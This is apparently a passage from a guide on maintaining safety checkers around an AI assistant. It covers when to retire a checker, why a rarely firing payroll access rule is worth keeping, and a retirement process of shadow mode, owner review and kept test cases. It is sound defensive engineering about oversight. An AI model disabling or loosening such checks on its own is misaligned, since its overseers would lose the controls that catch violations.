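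A checker should be removed if removing it doesn't change the number of misses in a test that includes the violations it is meant to catch. Wu applies this to single rules, treating a rule as dead code if the system still blocks the past incident it guards against when the rule is switched off. A checker should also be removed if its false refusals do more harm than the misses it prevents, and neither a new threshold nor a narrower scope helps. The same applies if it no longer has a purpose, for example because the assistant no longer has the tool that the checker guarded.

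A check that rarely blocks anything can still be worth keeping. The payroll access rule may go months without stopping a serious violation, but it takes 5 ms and makes few mistakes, and a single missed violation could expose someone's salary. A prompted model that reads every answer and finds nothing the other checks miss is much harder to justify.

The company should first return the checker to shadow mode for a month and have someone review what it would have blocked. If the policy's owner agrees that nothing important got through, the company can switch the checker off, delete its access rights and keep its test cases. The remaining checks should pass those cases after every later change.
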